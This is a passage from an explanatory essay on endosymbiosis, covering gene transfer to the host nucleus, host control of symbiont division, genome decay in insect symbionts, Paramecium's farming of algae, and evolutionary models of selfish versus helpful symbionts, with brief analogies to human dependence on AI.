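Kelly doubts that this is the whole explanation, because organelle genes often mutate no faster than nuclear ones and chloroplasts largely escape the ratchet. He proposes that transfer also saves energy. A human cell has two copies of each nuclear gene but about 5,000 copies of its mitochondrial DNA, so moving a gene of 1,000 DNA letters to the nucleus saves the cell from maintaining roughly five million letters. Kelly calculates that, for most genes, this saves more energy than importing the protein uses, across a wide range of cell sizes and import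 energies. The saving could therefore have been large enough for selection to act on, but the calculations can't show that it drove transfers in cells that lived over a billion years ago.

### Why some genes stayed behind

If moving genes to the host is common and often beneficial, it's odd that organelles still have any. An old explanation is that some proteins are hard to import into the organelle. Proteins that sit inside membranes repel water, and the cell may have trouble pulling them in or may deliver them to the wrong compartment.

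Veeraragavan and colleagues describe their group's test of this and rival ideas on thousands of mitochondrial genomes. Genes were more likely to have stayed in the mitochondrion if they coded for water-repelling proteins, were rich in the DNA letters G and C, or coded for proteins at the centre of their complex. A model using the first two features also predicted retention in data the group had held back. They suspect that G and C make a gene more stable in the mitochondrion's harsh chemistry, but call this speculative. Their method can rank hypotheses, which is weaker than testing one by experiment.

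The chloroplast protein D1 is a known problem for the import explanation. D1 repels water, is essential for photosynthesis, and comes from a chloroplast gene in every known species. But researchers have engineered plants to make it from a nuclear gene, as Allen (2026) points out in *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane*.

Allen's own explanation is that each organelle needs to adjust its own machinery. Photosynthesis passes electrons along a chain of protein complexes, and if one complex falls behind, electrons leak out and damage the cell. Allen imagines a cell with 100 chloroplasts whose genes have all moved to the nucleus. One chloroplast runs short of a complex called photosystem I. The nucleus can respond by making more of the protein, but it can't deliver it to that chloroplast alone, so the other 99 get too much and go out of balance. If each chloroplast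 keeps the key genes, it can correct its own shortage.

Experiments support the local-control part of this account. Isolated pea chloroplasts made different sets of proteins depending on the state of their electron chain, with no nucleus present to direct them. This shows that chloroplasts can regulate their own genes, though it doesn't prove that the genes stayed for that reason. Algae with only one chloroplast also keep chloroplast genes, even though their nucleus has no delivery problem. Allen counts these algae in favour of his hypothesis, but the limited transfer window would also explain them.

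Comparisons between species also support the idea. Veeraragavan and colleagues report that organelles tend to have fewer genes in parasites living inside other organisms, where conditions are stable and the demand for energy is low. Organelles tend to keep more genes in species that face harsh or changeable conditions, such as those in deserts. Kelly argues that genes also stay in organelles because, when a cell needs huge amounts of a protein, importing every molecule takes more energy than storing thousands of copies of the gene.

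These explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for some of the genes. If Allen is right, the symbiont kept the work that the host could not control well from a distance.

### Host control without gene transfer

A host can control a symbiont without acquiring its genes. Here, a host controls a process in the symbiont if that process cannot run without something the host's genes supply. This can happen when the symbiont loses an essential gene outright, as bacteria inside insects often do, and the host already makes an equivalent protein or later evolves a way to send one in.

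The ancestor of the photosynthetic amoeba *Paulinella* took in a cyanobacterium about 124 million years ago, independently of the event that produced plant chloroplasts. Neither partner can now survive alone. The resulting organelle, the chromatophore, still has about a million DNA letters, compared with 80,000 to 200,000 in the plastids of plants and algae. In *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control*, Gabr, Stephens and Bhattacharya (2022) estimate that only 40 to 50 genes have moved to the nucleus.

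Gabr and colleagues used the genomes of both partners to work out which partner can carry out each step in copying DNA and making its building blocks. One building block takes six steps to make. Both genomes have genes for five of them, but only the nucleus has genes for the remaining step, so the chromatophore can't make this building block without the host. One of the genes for that step encodes a protein with a signal that directs it into the chromatophore.

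The missing gene may have been lost by chance. Because the host could already make a similar protein, it only needed a new signal to direct that protein to the chromatophore, which is a much easier route to control than moving a whole set of genes. But the evidence comes from genome sequences. Gabr and colleagues speculate that the host could use these missing steps to regulate when the chromatophore divides.

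Researchers have shown directly that *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled parasite of insects, controls the division of the bacterium living inside it. Each cell houses one bacterium, whose ancestors moved in 40 to 120 million years ago. *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei* (Hammond, Chmelová and colleagues, 2026) maps where the cell's proteins are. The researchers broke the cells open, spun the contents at increasing speeds and recorded which proteins settled together. Of the 430 proteins they confidently placed in or at the bacterium, 11 came from host genes. They already knew of four of these, and confirmed a fifth by attaching a fluorescent tag and watching it light up at the bacterium. The other six still need to be checked this way.

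Earlier experiments had shown that the bacterium needs two host proteins to divide. One of them gathers at the point where the bacterium splits, but only late in its division. It didn't appear at the bacterium in the new map, so the count of 11 probably leaves out other proteins that visit briefly.

Only one gene is known to have moved from this bacterium to the nucleus, and its protein goes to a neighbouring compartment instead of back to the bacterium. All the host proteins found at the bacterium so far seem to come from the host's own ancestors. The host therefore gained some control over the bacterium's division with almost no gene transfer.

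The host and the bacterium still depend on each other for nutrients. The bacterium makes haem, an iron-containing molecule that the host needs. The host carries out the first three steps of breaking down sugar, because the bacterium has lost the enzymes for them. Their dependence may be unequal, since researchers have removed the bacterium from at least one strain of *Angomonas* and kept the host alive, but they have failed to do this with the strain that Hammond and colleagues mapped.

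| Partnership | Approximate age | Genes known to have moved to the nucleus | Host's part in the symbiont's reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroplasts of plants and algae | Over 1 billion years | 600 to 1,000, or several thousand by some estimates | Host genes encode all the proteins that copy plastid DNA, except one in some algae |
| *Paulinella* | 124 million years | 40 to 50 | Host genes encode essential steps in making DNA's building blocks |
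| *Angomonas deanei* | 40 to 120 million years | 1 | Two host proteins are essential for division |

The partnerships in *Paulinella* and *Angomonas* may be about the same age, yet dozens of genes have moved to the host in *Paulinella* and only one in *Angomonas*. Time alone evidently doesn't determine how far gene transfer goes, and neither partnership will necessarily go as far as chloroplasts did.

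### Who drove the process

Biologists disagree about whether the host or the symbiont contributed more to the change. The argument is mainly about the machinery that imports proteins into the organelle, because host proteins couldn't take over the organelle's work until they could get inside. On the "insiders" view, this machinery evolved in the bacterium from proteins it already used for other purposes. Gross and Bhattacharya (2011), in *Endosymbiont or host*, defend an "outsiders" view, in which most of the innovation took place in the host's genome and host proteins gained access from the outer membrane inwards.

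Gross and Bhattacharya mainly argue that bacteria trapped inside cells tend to lose genes and accumulate damage, so complicated new machinery is unlikely to evolve in their genomes. As the symbiont deteriorated, hosts that could compensate for its failures did better. They also point out that in every species studied, the genes for the import machinery are now in the nucleus.

The insiders also have evidence, since several parts of the machinery in both mitochondria and chloroplasts clearly descend from bacterial proteins. Gross and Bhattacharya reply that copies of the genes for those proteins could have moved to the nucleus first and changed there. That is possible, but a gene's present location is weak evidence of where it first acquired its function, and they accept that some of the pores may have begun to evolve inside the bacterium. *Paulinella* and *Angomonas* fit the outsiders' view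 better, because host proteins play a large part in both and few genes have moved.

Biologists also disagree about whether the partnership benefited both sides from the start. In *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, Zachar and Boza (2020) argue that mitochondria probably began in exploitation, with the host eating or farming the bacteria or the bacteria infecting the host. They base this partly on the protein through which mitochondria release ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. If the bacteria had evolved this protein themselves, a mutant that switched it off would have kept its energy and outgrown the others in the same host. This problem would not arise if the host had supplied the protein. Zachar and Boza acknowledge that competition between hosts might have kept such mutants in check, and that no direct evidence settles how the partnership began. The fact that both sides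 benefit now doesn't settle it either, because the relationship has had more than a billion years to change.

### Needed, but unable to reproduce alone

Plants depend on their chloroplasts for almost all their energy, yet a chloroplast can't copy its own DNA without proteins encoded in the plant's nucleus. In the bargaining example, two parties with equally bad outside options would split the surplus evenly. A plant and its chloroplasts would both die if separated, but most of the genes needed to reproduce the partnership are in the plant's nucleus. Comparing humans to mitochondria therefore requires looking at who controls reproduction as well as who needs whom.

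The host does not fully control its organelles. An organelle genome that copies itself unusually fast can spread within a cell even if it harms the host. *Modes and mechanisms for the inheritance of mitochondria and plastids in pathogenic protists* describes the hypothesis that inheriting organelles from only one parent evolved to limit this spread by preventing different organelle genomes from competing in the same offspring.

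Being indispensable is also not always permanent. Some parasites that live without oxygen have lost their mitochondrial DNA, and Veeraragavan and colleagues mention one organism that has no trace of a mitochondrion left. The bacteria that became mitochondria have been successful in numbers, with descendants in nearly every animal and plant cell. But those descendants can no longer reproduce without the host, and the host's need for them did not prevent that.

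## Bacteria that live inside insects: lost functions and replaced partners

Mitochondria and chloroplasts lost their independence partly because their genes moved to the host's nucleus. Some bacteria that live inside insects have lost much of their independence without such a transfer. Most of their missing genes decayed and disappeared.

The best-studied example is *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives inside aphids. Aphids drink plant sap, which contains too little of the amino acids that animals need but can't make, and *Buchnera* makes them. *Heritable symbiosis* (Bennett and Moran, 2015) reports that *Buchnera* colonised an ancestor of today's aphids about 150 million years ago and that almost all of the 5,000 aphid species still have it. The bacteria live in special cells called bacteriocytes and pass from mother to offspring.

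Buchnera genomes have between 412,000 and 671,000 DNA letters, according to *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers*. The smallest genome that researchers have designed for a bacterium able to grow on its own has 531,000 letters (Michalik, Franco and colleagues, 2026, *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*), about a tenth as many as the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. Buchnera's surviving genes also differ between kinds of aphid. *Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts* counted 684 genes across Buchnera from 72 kinds of aphid, but only 256 were present in all 72.

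Aphids have some working genes of bacterial origin. *Lateral gene transfer between prokaryotes and multicellular eukaryotes* (Ros and Hurst, 2009) discusses two that are highly active in the bacteriocytes and probably make up for genes Buchnera lacks. Both seem to have come from other bacteria, so they aren't evidence that Buchnera's own genes moved to the host.

### How the genome decays

As in organelles, natural selection stops preserving a symbiont's gene once the host supplies what the gene provided. The host's food can have the same effect. Some aphids live in galls, which are swellings on plants, and their Buchnera have lost the genes for making certain nutrients. Bennett and Moran think this is because gall sap is richer. An aphid whose Buchnera have lost those genes can't easily return to poorer sap.

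Useful genes can decay too, because each mother passes on only a few bacteria. In a small population, chance can outweigh selection. A slightly inefficient bacterium may spread because it happened to get into the eggs instead of a better one.

Buchnera also reproduces only by copying itself, so harmful mutations build up through Muller's ratchet. Suppose the healthiest Buchnera in a population have three harmful mutations each, and all the others have at least four. If the healthiest ones leave no descendants, the minimum becomes four. Because Buchnera don't exchange DNA, that minimum can fall only if a new mutation reverses an old one, which is very rare. If they did exchange DNA, two damaged lineages could combine their undamaged stretches into a genome with three mutations again.

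Proteins from insect symbionts work less efficiently and are less stable in heat than the equivalent proteins from free-living relatives. *Buchnera* constantly makes a protein that stabilises other proteins, at levels *E. coli* reaches only under extreme heat. Bennett and Moran also describe an earthworm bacterium that lives a similarly sheltered life, but is inherited from both parents and still takes up foreign DNA. Its genome has not shrunk. This single case supports the idea that how a symbiont passes between generations matters more than how long it has lived in a host.

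Selection among aphids limits the ratchet by removing the most harmful mutations, because aphids whose Buchnera function very poorly have fewer offspring. It also limits mutant bacteria that spread within a host at the host's expense, as fast-copying organelle genomes do.

### Losing control over reproduction

Many of the missing genes once let the bacteria regulate themselves. Whittle, Barreaux and colleagues (2021), in *Insect-host control of obligate, intracellular symbiont density*, report that *Buchnera* has kept most of its genes for making amino acids but has lost nearly all the mechanisms its ancestors used to adjust gene activity when conditions changed. *Blochmannia*, a symbiont of carpenter ants, has no known mechanism for starting to copy its DNA. *Wigglesworthia*, which makes vitamins for tsetse flies, lacks the gene for a protein that starts the copying. *Vidania*, a symbiont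 of sap-feeding insects called planthoppers, has kept between two and eight of the more than 30 genes that *E. coli* uses to copy DNA.

These gaps suggest hosts control when their symbionts multiply, and some experiments support this. When researchers fed tsetse flies a form of thiamine, one of the vitamins *Wigglesworthia* makes, the flies had fewer of the bacteria. Cereal weevils need their symbionts to build a hard outer shell, and once the shell is finished, the weevils digest the bacteria in their bacteriocytes. Females keep a separate population in their ovaries, so the next generation still receives them. Each adult needs most of its bacteria for only a short time, even though the species depends on them permanently.

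Whittle and colleagues suggest that insects may have gained control over their symbiotic bacteria as a by-product of compensating for the bacteria's failures. Insects that compensated had more offspring, so the bacteria could have lost control even if selection never favoured host control itself. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about humans, who might lose influence without any AI seeking it.

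### The host is trapped as well

Aphids depend on the bacterium Buchnera for more than food. Without it, females have few or no offspring even when their diet contains enough nutrients. Bennett and Moran attribute this to mutations that spread during the long period when every aphid had Buchnera. These mutations would have harmed an aphid without the bacterium but did no harm while it was present.

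An aphid therefore depends on a partner with weaknesses of its own. Heat that an aphid could survive can kill its Buchnera. A mutation that makes Buchnera even more sensitive to heat has spread in pea aphid populations that live in constantly cool conditions. Aphids have also lost many genes for fighting bacteria. This loss may have made it easier for Buchnera to settle in them, but it leaves them vulnerable to infection.

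*Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas* reports that in some cicadas, the symbiont *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages that live in separate cells, each with only some of the original genes. A cicada may therefore need to maintain several kinds of bacteria to get what one used to provide. Michalik and colleagues suggest that periodical cicadas, in which the splitting is extreme, may be in a spiral that could end in extinction.

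Gene loss isn't always bad for the host, though. Whittle and colleagues cite metabolic models in which symbionts with smaller genomes needed fewer resources to maintain and made amino acids more efficiently. Gene loss can also nearly stop once every remaining gene is essential. *Vidania* and another planthopper symbiont, *Sulcia*, have lived with their hosts for about 263 million years, and most of their genomes have changed fairly little in content.

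Aphids and Buchnera both do badly if they separate. Buchnera can't live outside its host's cells, but an aphid can sometimes acquire a different bacterium, depending on which other microbes are available.

### Adding a partner or replacing one

Many insects pick up additional symbionts. A new arrival usually has a large genome and can do much of what the old symbiont does. One of them can then lose a gene that both carry without harming the host, and chance may partly determine which one loses it. Often each ends up with abilities the other lacks, so the host needs both. In the cedar aphid *Cinara cedri*, *Buchnera* lives alongside a second bacterium, *Serratia*. The *Buchnera* genome is smaller in this aphid than in most others and lacks several genes for making amino acids that *Serratia* still has.

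In other cases the old symbiont disappears. Biologists infer this by comparing the family trees of hosts and bacteria. The bacterium *Nardonella* colonised an ancestor of weevils about 125 million years ago, and many weevils still have it. Grain weevils descend from the same ancestor but have a relative of the bacterium *Sodalis* instead. The simplest explanation is that their ancestors had *Nardonella* and lost it.

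Some spittlebugs, which also feed on sap, show how a replacement may begin. A relative of *Sodalis* has replaced their symbiont *Zinderia*, but it lives in a different type of cell from the one *Zinderia* occupies in other spittlebugs. Bennett and Moran infer that the two bacteria lived in the same insects for a time. During that period, the new bacterium would have looked like an addition rather than a threat to the old one.

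Even Buchnera can be replaced. Aphids without it grow slowly and are sterile, but Koga, Tsuchida and Fukatsu found in *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis* that a bacterium aphids don't normally need can compensate for its loss. Buchnera has also been replaced in nature, in *Geopemphigus* aphids. Chong and Moran (2018) sequenced its replacement in *Evolutionary loss and replacement of Buchnera, the obligate endosymbiont of aphids*. The new bacterium has lost many genes but, like Buchnera, can still make amino acids and vitamins. Such replacements seem to be rare. *Unity Makes Strength*, a 2019 review, reports only two known cases in aphids, although many aphids carry other microbes that might have taken over.

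| Insects | Older symbiont | Newcomer | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cinara cedri* aphids | *Buchnera* | *Serratia* | Aphid needs both | Bennett and Moran |
| *Geopemphigus* aphids | *Buchnera* | Another bacterium | Replacement | Chong and Moran |
| Cerataphidini aphids | *Buchnera* | Yeast-like fungus | Replacement | *Unity Makes Strength* |
| Grain weevils | *Nardonella* | *Sodalis* relative | Replacement | Bennett and Moran |
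| Some spittlebugs | *Zinderia* | *Sodalis* relative | Replacement, while *Sulcia* remains | Bennett and Moran |
| Some cicadas | A bacterium | Relative of insect-killing fungi | Probable replacement | Hoffmann and Cooper |

A replacement may only restart the process. The new symbiont also passes from mother to offspring in small numbers, so its genome begins to decay. Mealybugs, another group of sap-feeding insects, carry relatives of *Sodalis* at different stages of this decline. *Retention of an Endosymbiont for the Production of a Single Molecule* (Garber, Garcia de la Filia Molina and colleagues, 2024) reports that their genomes range from 3.7 million DNA letters in what are probably recent arrivals to 350,000 in older ones.

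### What keeps a symbiont in place

The mealybug that Garber and colleagues studied has three symbionts. The smallest *Sodalis* relative among them has only three genes that help make essential amino acids. The other two symbionts both have a version of one of these genes, so that gene doesn't make the bacterium indispensable. The other two genes produce carbamoyl phosphate, which the insect needs to make the amino acid arginine. Neither the insect nor the other symbionts have these two genes, so Garber and colleagues expect the bacterium to be "currently safe from extinction". That could change if another microbe with the same two genes moved in.

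A symbiont's genome may shrink further when the symbiont has less left to do. Michalik and colleagues surveyed 149 planthopper species and found genomes of the symbiont *Vidania* with only about 50,000 letters, the smallest of any known bacterium apart from organelles. Two of these genomes evolved separately from an ancestor with a genome about three times as large. In both, *Vidania* had kept the ability to make only one amino acid, phenylalanine, which insects use to build their outer shell. Other bacteria in the same insects had nearly complete sets of genes for making amino acids.

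Michalik and colleagues conclude that new microbes and changes in diet probably reduced the need for *Vidania*'s other functions. They can't tell from their data whether the new microbes or the gene losses came first. In several other species, they found no obvious source for many of the functions *Vidania* had lost. Diet may explain some of those cases. Certain leafhoppers that switched from sap to the contents of plant cells may have lost their old symbionts altogether, probably because their new food supplied what the bacteria used to make.

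Bacteria in termite guts may have gone even further. Many termites rely on single-celled organisms called flagellates to digest wood, and some flagellates contain bacteria called Endomicrobia. In *Genome reduction and horizontal gene transfer in the evolution of Endomicrobia*, Mies, Hervé and colleagues (2024) compared 106 Endomicrobia genomes, including those of close relatives that live freely in the gut. The genomes of the bacteria inside flagellates averaged 1.13 million DNA letters, about half the 2.11 million average of most other groups.

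Biologists have long thought that these bacteria supply their hosts with amino acids. The free-living relatives can make almost all of them, and some lineages inside flagellates can still make up to 15, but one lineage has lost nearly all of these abilities. Another has acquired a gene for importing ATP, the cell's energy carrier, from its host. Parasites often have such genes, but some free-living bacteria do too. Mies and colleagues suggest that some Endomicrobia may now be only a burden on their hosts, and expect other bacteria in the same flagellates to replace those that no longer function properly.

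This evidence comes from genomes, and nobody has shown that removing the bacteria would help the flagellates. Unlike Buchnera, Endomicrobia have acquired new genes from other gut bacteria and kept most of their genes for copying and repairing DNA, so Muller's ratchet explains their decline less well.

In these cases, the host's need for a function preserves the function, but it protects the organism performing it only while no substitute is available. *Geopemphigus* aphids still need amino acids, but now get them from a source other than *Buchnera*. Even when a substitute is available, the old symbiont may survive by specialising in something the newcomer can't do. If the host stops needing the function, as those leafhoppers may have done, even a unique ability to perform it offers no protection.

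Human skills don't decay through mutation, so we can learn little about people from the ratchet itself. The point about substitutes applies more readily. If AI companies need expert feedback to train their systems, human experts have bargaining power only until another source of feedback is good enough.

### The partnerships nobody can study

These examples may make rescue look more common than it was. If 100 groups of insects had failing symbionts, and 10 found replacements while the other 90 died out, a biologist sequencing living insects would find only the 10 and might conclude that insects usually find a new partner in time. These numbers are made up, and the true number of extinctions could be small. Bennett and Moran think that symbiont decay may sometimes drive hosts extinct, but note that most of these partnerships are millions of years old. They infer that new host species must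 often have formed faster than old ones died out, although this inference is also based on groups that still exist.

Some replacements are equally hard to detect. Biologists can tell that grain weevils once had *Nardonella* because other weevils still have it. If every weevil had switched to a new symbiont, there might be no sign that *Nardonella* had ever lived in them.

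## Paramecium and its algae: who controls the partnership

Aphids and *Buchnera* do so badly apart that it's hard to measure what each gains from the other. *Paramecium bursaria* and its algae are easier to study because many of them can still live alone. *Paramecium bursaria* is a single-celled predator, 0.1 to 0.15 millimetres long, that eats other microbes in ponds. It holds roughly 300 to 700 green algae of the genus *Chlorella*, each in its own small compartment. When the host divides, both daughter cells inherit algae.

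The algae use sunlight to make maltose, a sugar. They pass an estimated 57 percent of the carbon they capture to the host (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019, *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*). In return, the host supplies carbon dioxide and the nitrogen that the algae need to make proteins and chlorophyll. Biologists have not settled which compound carries the nitrogen, though amino acids are one candidate.

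### Growing the partners together and apart

Researchers can kill the algae with chemicals that spare the host, or break the host open with ultrasound and collect the algae. They can then compare how fast each partner grows alone and in the partnership. In experiments that Sørensen and colleagues review, hosts grew faster without algae in the dark but faster with them in bright light. The algae grew faster alone at every light level, and living in a host slowed their growth more as the light increased.

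Hosts also changed how many algae they carried. They carried the most in dim light, and fewer in the dark, where algae make no sugar, or in bright light, where each alga makes more. A mathematical model suggests that this pattern minimises the nitrogen a host gives up for each unit of carbon it receives. Measurements of photosynthesis suggested that algae inside hosts were more limited by nitrogen than free-living algae.

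In these experiments the host gained and the algae lost. In Nash's bargaining model, a party that could do better alone would refuse the deal. The algae can't refuse or leave, because hosts swallow them and then keep them behind a membrane, so being able to do better alone is of little use to them.

The host is nevertheless more likely to need its algae than the algae are to need their host. In the five pairings that Minter and colleagues tested, three hosts needed algae to sustain themselves, but only one set of algae needed a host to grow. One of those three hosts died without its algae, and it also grew slowest with them. Two of the three had lived in laboratories since the 1990s, longer than the independent hosts, so dependence may be less common in ponds.

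### Digesting the algae

In *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival*, Okada, Fujiwara and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the host runs out of prey. All hosts without algae were dead by day 17. Hosts with algae survived for at least three weeks in the light, and the number of algae in each stayed about the same.

The algae kept dividing while their number stayed constant. Okada and colleagues put the cultures on a cycle of 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, which makes *Chlorella* divide at night, and counted the algae that were partway through division. With nitrogen in the water, the algae were multiplying at about 16 percent a day after a week of starvation and 5.5 percent after three weeks. The hosts must have been eating roughly as many algae as division produced, and under the microscope the researchers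 could see algae being digested.

Starved hosts digested far more algae in the dark. At the peak, they were digesting 32.7 percent of their algae at once, compared with 3.8 percent in the light. Hosts in the light digested more when the water contained nitrogen (the peak without it was 1.9 percent), probably because the algae multiplied faster. Hosts with plenty of bacteria to eat still digested some algae, though less than starved hosts did. The researchers kept each host in a separate well to make sure it wasn't digesting algae from dead neighbours.

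The algae also benefited in these experiments. Free-living *Chlorella* in water without nitrogen doubled in number over a week, then almost stopped dividing and lost their colour. Algae inside starved hosts in the same water stayed green and kept dividing. The host apparently supplies its surviving algae with nitrogen from those it has digested. Ammonium, a nitrogen-containing waste product, built up in the water around hosts kept in the dark, but not around those in the light, whose algae could use it. Some bacteria survived the antibiotics in these cultures and may have helped recycle the nitrogen.

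Algae therefore do better alone in well-fed laboratory cultures, but not in water without nitrogen. Free-living algae in a pond also face viruses and predators. Living inside Paramecium can protect the algae as a group even if many of them die, as a farmer protects a herd but slaughters many of its animals.

The host can't digest all its algae without harming itself. *Mutualism on the edge* (Jenkins, 2024) describes how the host kills an alga by detaching the alga's compartment from the cell's outer membrane and adding digestive enzymes. When a host digests many algae at once, the RNA they release interferes with the host's genes. This harm probably discourages mass digestion, much as a punishment would, though the algae don't intend it.

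### How exploitation can become mutual benefit

Sørensen and colleagues call the partnership exploitative because the host gains at the algae's expense and holds every known means of control. Other biologists still describe it as mutualism, including Asari and Kodama (2026) in *Mitochondrial density and cell area changes in the ciliate Paramecium bursaria*. The disagreement is partly about the algae's alternative, since life in a host is worse for them than life in a flask full of nutrients but may be better than life in a nutrient-poor pond.

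Corals have a similar arrangement. Their algae double in number every 3 days when living freely but every 70 to 100 days inside the coral, and they give the coral about 95 percent of what they make by photosynthesis. The smaller partner can also begin as the exploiter. Sørensen and colleagues cite a study that examined 42 kinds of bacteria that now benefit their hosts and inferred that 32 began as parasites and only 9 as mutualists.

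Law and Dieckmann, whose model Sørensen and colleagues describe, worked out how a captive could come to benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that an alga would leave 10 descendants in a pond without predators. With predators, it has to put so many resources into defence that it leaves only 4. Inside a host, it needs no defences but has to give up sugar, and it leaves 6, so it does better inside than outside. Vertical transmission, in which symbionts pass from parent to offspring, then benefits both partners, and once it has evolved, the alga has little chance of escaping.

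By the usual definition this is now a mutualism, because each partner does better with the other than without. But the alga would have been better off if the host had never existed. Similarly, the humans in the bargaining example who had lost their skills gained from AI but had less than before. Nobody has shown that *Chlorella* followed this path. Algae inside *Paramecium* have thinner cell walls than free-living ones, which fits the model, but that doesn't show that they save enough to make up for the lost sugar.

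Adapting to life in a host can also make a symbiont worse at living alone. *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* (Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers moved the bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* through a series of squid hosts. Mutations in a single regulatory gene helped it colonise the squid and evade their immune systems, but made it less fit outside them. Such mutations can reduce a symbiont's independence much faster than the slow decay of unused genes, which is how *Buchnera* lost much of its independence.

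### When symbionts evolve to be selfish

These cases don't show whether hosts usually benefit more than their symbionts. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) modelled partners that can't live apart and found that conditions usually favour symbionts exploiting their hosts.

Natural selection acts on these symbionts at two levels. A symbiont that takes more for itself outcompetes others in the same host, but hosts with such symbionts leave fewer offspring. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how many symbionts each host carries. A symbiont that takes slightly more will often die out by chance if there are only a few in the host, but is more likely to take over if there are thousands.

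Symbionts can also spread by horizontal transmission, moving between hosts that aren't parent and offspring. This brings more symbionts into competition, which makes selection for greed more effective. Leaving aside any bias in which mutations occur, Lynch and colleagues find that symbionts evolve to help their hosts when

αN > β(K + 2mN)

Here N is the number of hosts, K is the number of symbionts in each, and m is the chance that a host picks up a symbiont from outside in a given generation. The parameter α is the strength of selection among hosts for helpful symbionts, and β is the strength of selection within a host for selfish ones. The table shows how many hosts it takes for helpful symbionts to evolve.

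| Symbionts per host (K) | Selection for selfishness relative to helpfulness (β/α) | Chance of an outside symbiont (m) | Hosts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | Over 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | Over 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | Over 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.25 | Over 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | No number is enough |

Strictly vertical transmission therefore favours cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. When selection is strong, a small change in the number of hosts can switch symbionts from extremely selfish to extremely helpful.

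Faster mutation in symbionts can also favour selfishness. If several mutations spread at once, they interfere with one another, and selection among hosts becomes less able to keep symbionts helpful. Shorter symbiont generations have a similar effect because they allow more mutations and more moves between hosts in each host generation.

As symbionts evolve to get better at taking from the host, the host evolves to get better at taking from them, and the two changes often cancel out. For example, a host might lose a fifth of its food to its symbionts and get back products worth exactly as much. Lynch and colleagues call this a stalemate, since the host ends up no better off than before the two began to evolve together. The partners would look highly adapted to each other, and neither could survive alone, so an observer could easily assume that both had gained.

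The model assumes that the host has no influence on which of its symbionts outcompete the others, but *Paramecium* may have some. It loses its algae if something stops their photosynthesis, and it may be able to favour productive algae over unproductive ones, as some plants do with their bacteria. Hosts with that ability should do better than the model predicts. The model also does not apply to the many *Paramecium* and algae that can live apart.

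### Host control in a simulation

Mitochondria and chloroplasts are the extreme case of host control, but they don't show that the larger partner always ends up in charge. *Intracellular signaling in proto-eukaryotes evolves to alleviate regulatory conflicts of endosymbiosis* (von der Dunk, Hogeweg and Snel, 2024) used a computer simulation to test how control evolves. One simple cell lived inside another, and neither could survive without the other. Each had its own genes for timing its growth and division. Gene products leaked between the two and disrupted this timing, and mutations could direct a product from one cell to the other.

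Ten populations started from identical cells, and three died out. Of the other seven, two evolved host control and one evolved symbiont control. In the remaining four, each partner influenced when the other divided. One of the populations with host control was the most successful and beat every rival in direct competition. Its host had taken over regulating the symbiont's genes, so both divided in step.

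That result seems to favour host control, but the other results are mixed. In earlier runs without leakage, hosts and symbionts evolved no signals at all. They stayed in balance because they grew at different rates depending on the food supply. Two of those populations outcompeted nearly all the populations that had evolved signals. Von der Dunk and colleagues say it is still an open question why host control evolved in the ancestors of complex cells. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome would occur.

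The host had an advantage even where control was shared. In one such population, it regulated six of the symbiont's genes, while the symbiont regulated one of the host's. Where the symbiont was in control, its signal did little more than let the host divide once there were enough symbionts for both daughter cells.

This simulation measured which partner regulates the other, while Lynch and colleagues measured which partner gains. A host could control when its symbionts divide and still be in a stalemate with them over resources.

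### The Red King effect

Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found in *The Red King Effect* that the slower-evolving species in a mutualism can get the larger share of the benefits. Evolving faster can be an advantage between parasites and hosts, since each has to keep up with the other's defences or attacks. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

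*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) gives a version with simple numbers. Members of two species meet in pairs, and each is either generous or selfish. If at least one is generous, both gain 2, and the generous ones share a loss of 1.

| | Partner generous | Partner selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from being generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Payoff from being selfish | 2 | 0 |

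Selfish individuals do better than generous ones when more than two-thirds of the other species are generous, and worse when fewer are. Suppose half of each species starts out generous. Generosity then spreads in both, but it passes two-thirds first in the species that evolves faster. From then on, selfish individuals do better in the slower species. The faster species ends up entirely generous and the slower one entirely selfish.

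If 90 percent of each species starts out generous, the faster species wins instead. Members of both species do better by being selfish, so the faster species becomes selfish first and the slower one is left to be generous. Speed is a disadvantage when both species start out less than two-thirds generous, which covers four-ninths of all possible starting points, and an advantage when both start above two-thirds, which covers one-ninth. In the remaining cases, one species starts above two-thirds and the other below, and speed doesn't affect which one wins, so the slower species wins more often overall.

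Gokhale and Traulsen then let 20 individuals interact at once, and a single generous one was still enough to produce the benefit. Someone else in such a large group will probably be generous, so selfishness is the better strategy once about 6 percent of the other species are generous. Nearly all starting points are above that threshold, and the faster species usually wins. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* that adding a reward for joint cooperation can reverse the result again.

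Why a species evolves quickly also matters. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) studied a mutualism with two workable arrangements, where each species prefers a different one. A shorter generation time affected which arrangement the species settled into at first. But rare mutations can later tip the species from one arrangement to the other, and over a long enough period generation time made no difference. Stronger selection and larger populations had a lasting effect whose direction depended on the payoffs. When both species did badly if both gave way, the population under stronger selection had the advantage at first and the disadvantage later. When giving way was less harmful, the order reversed.

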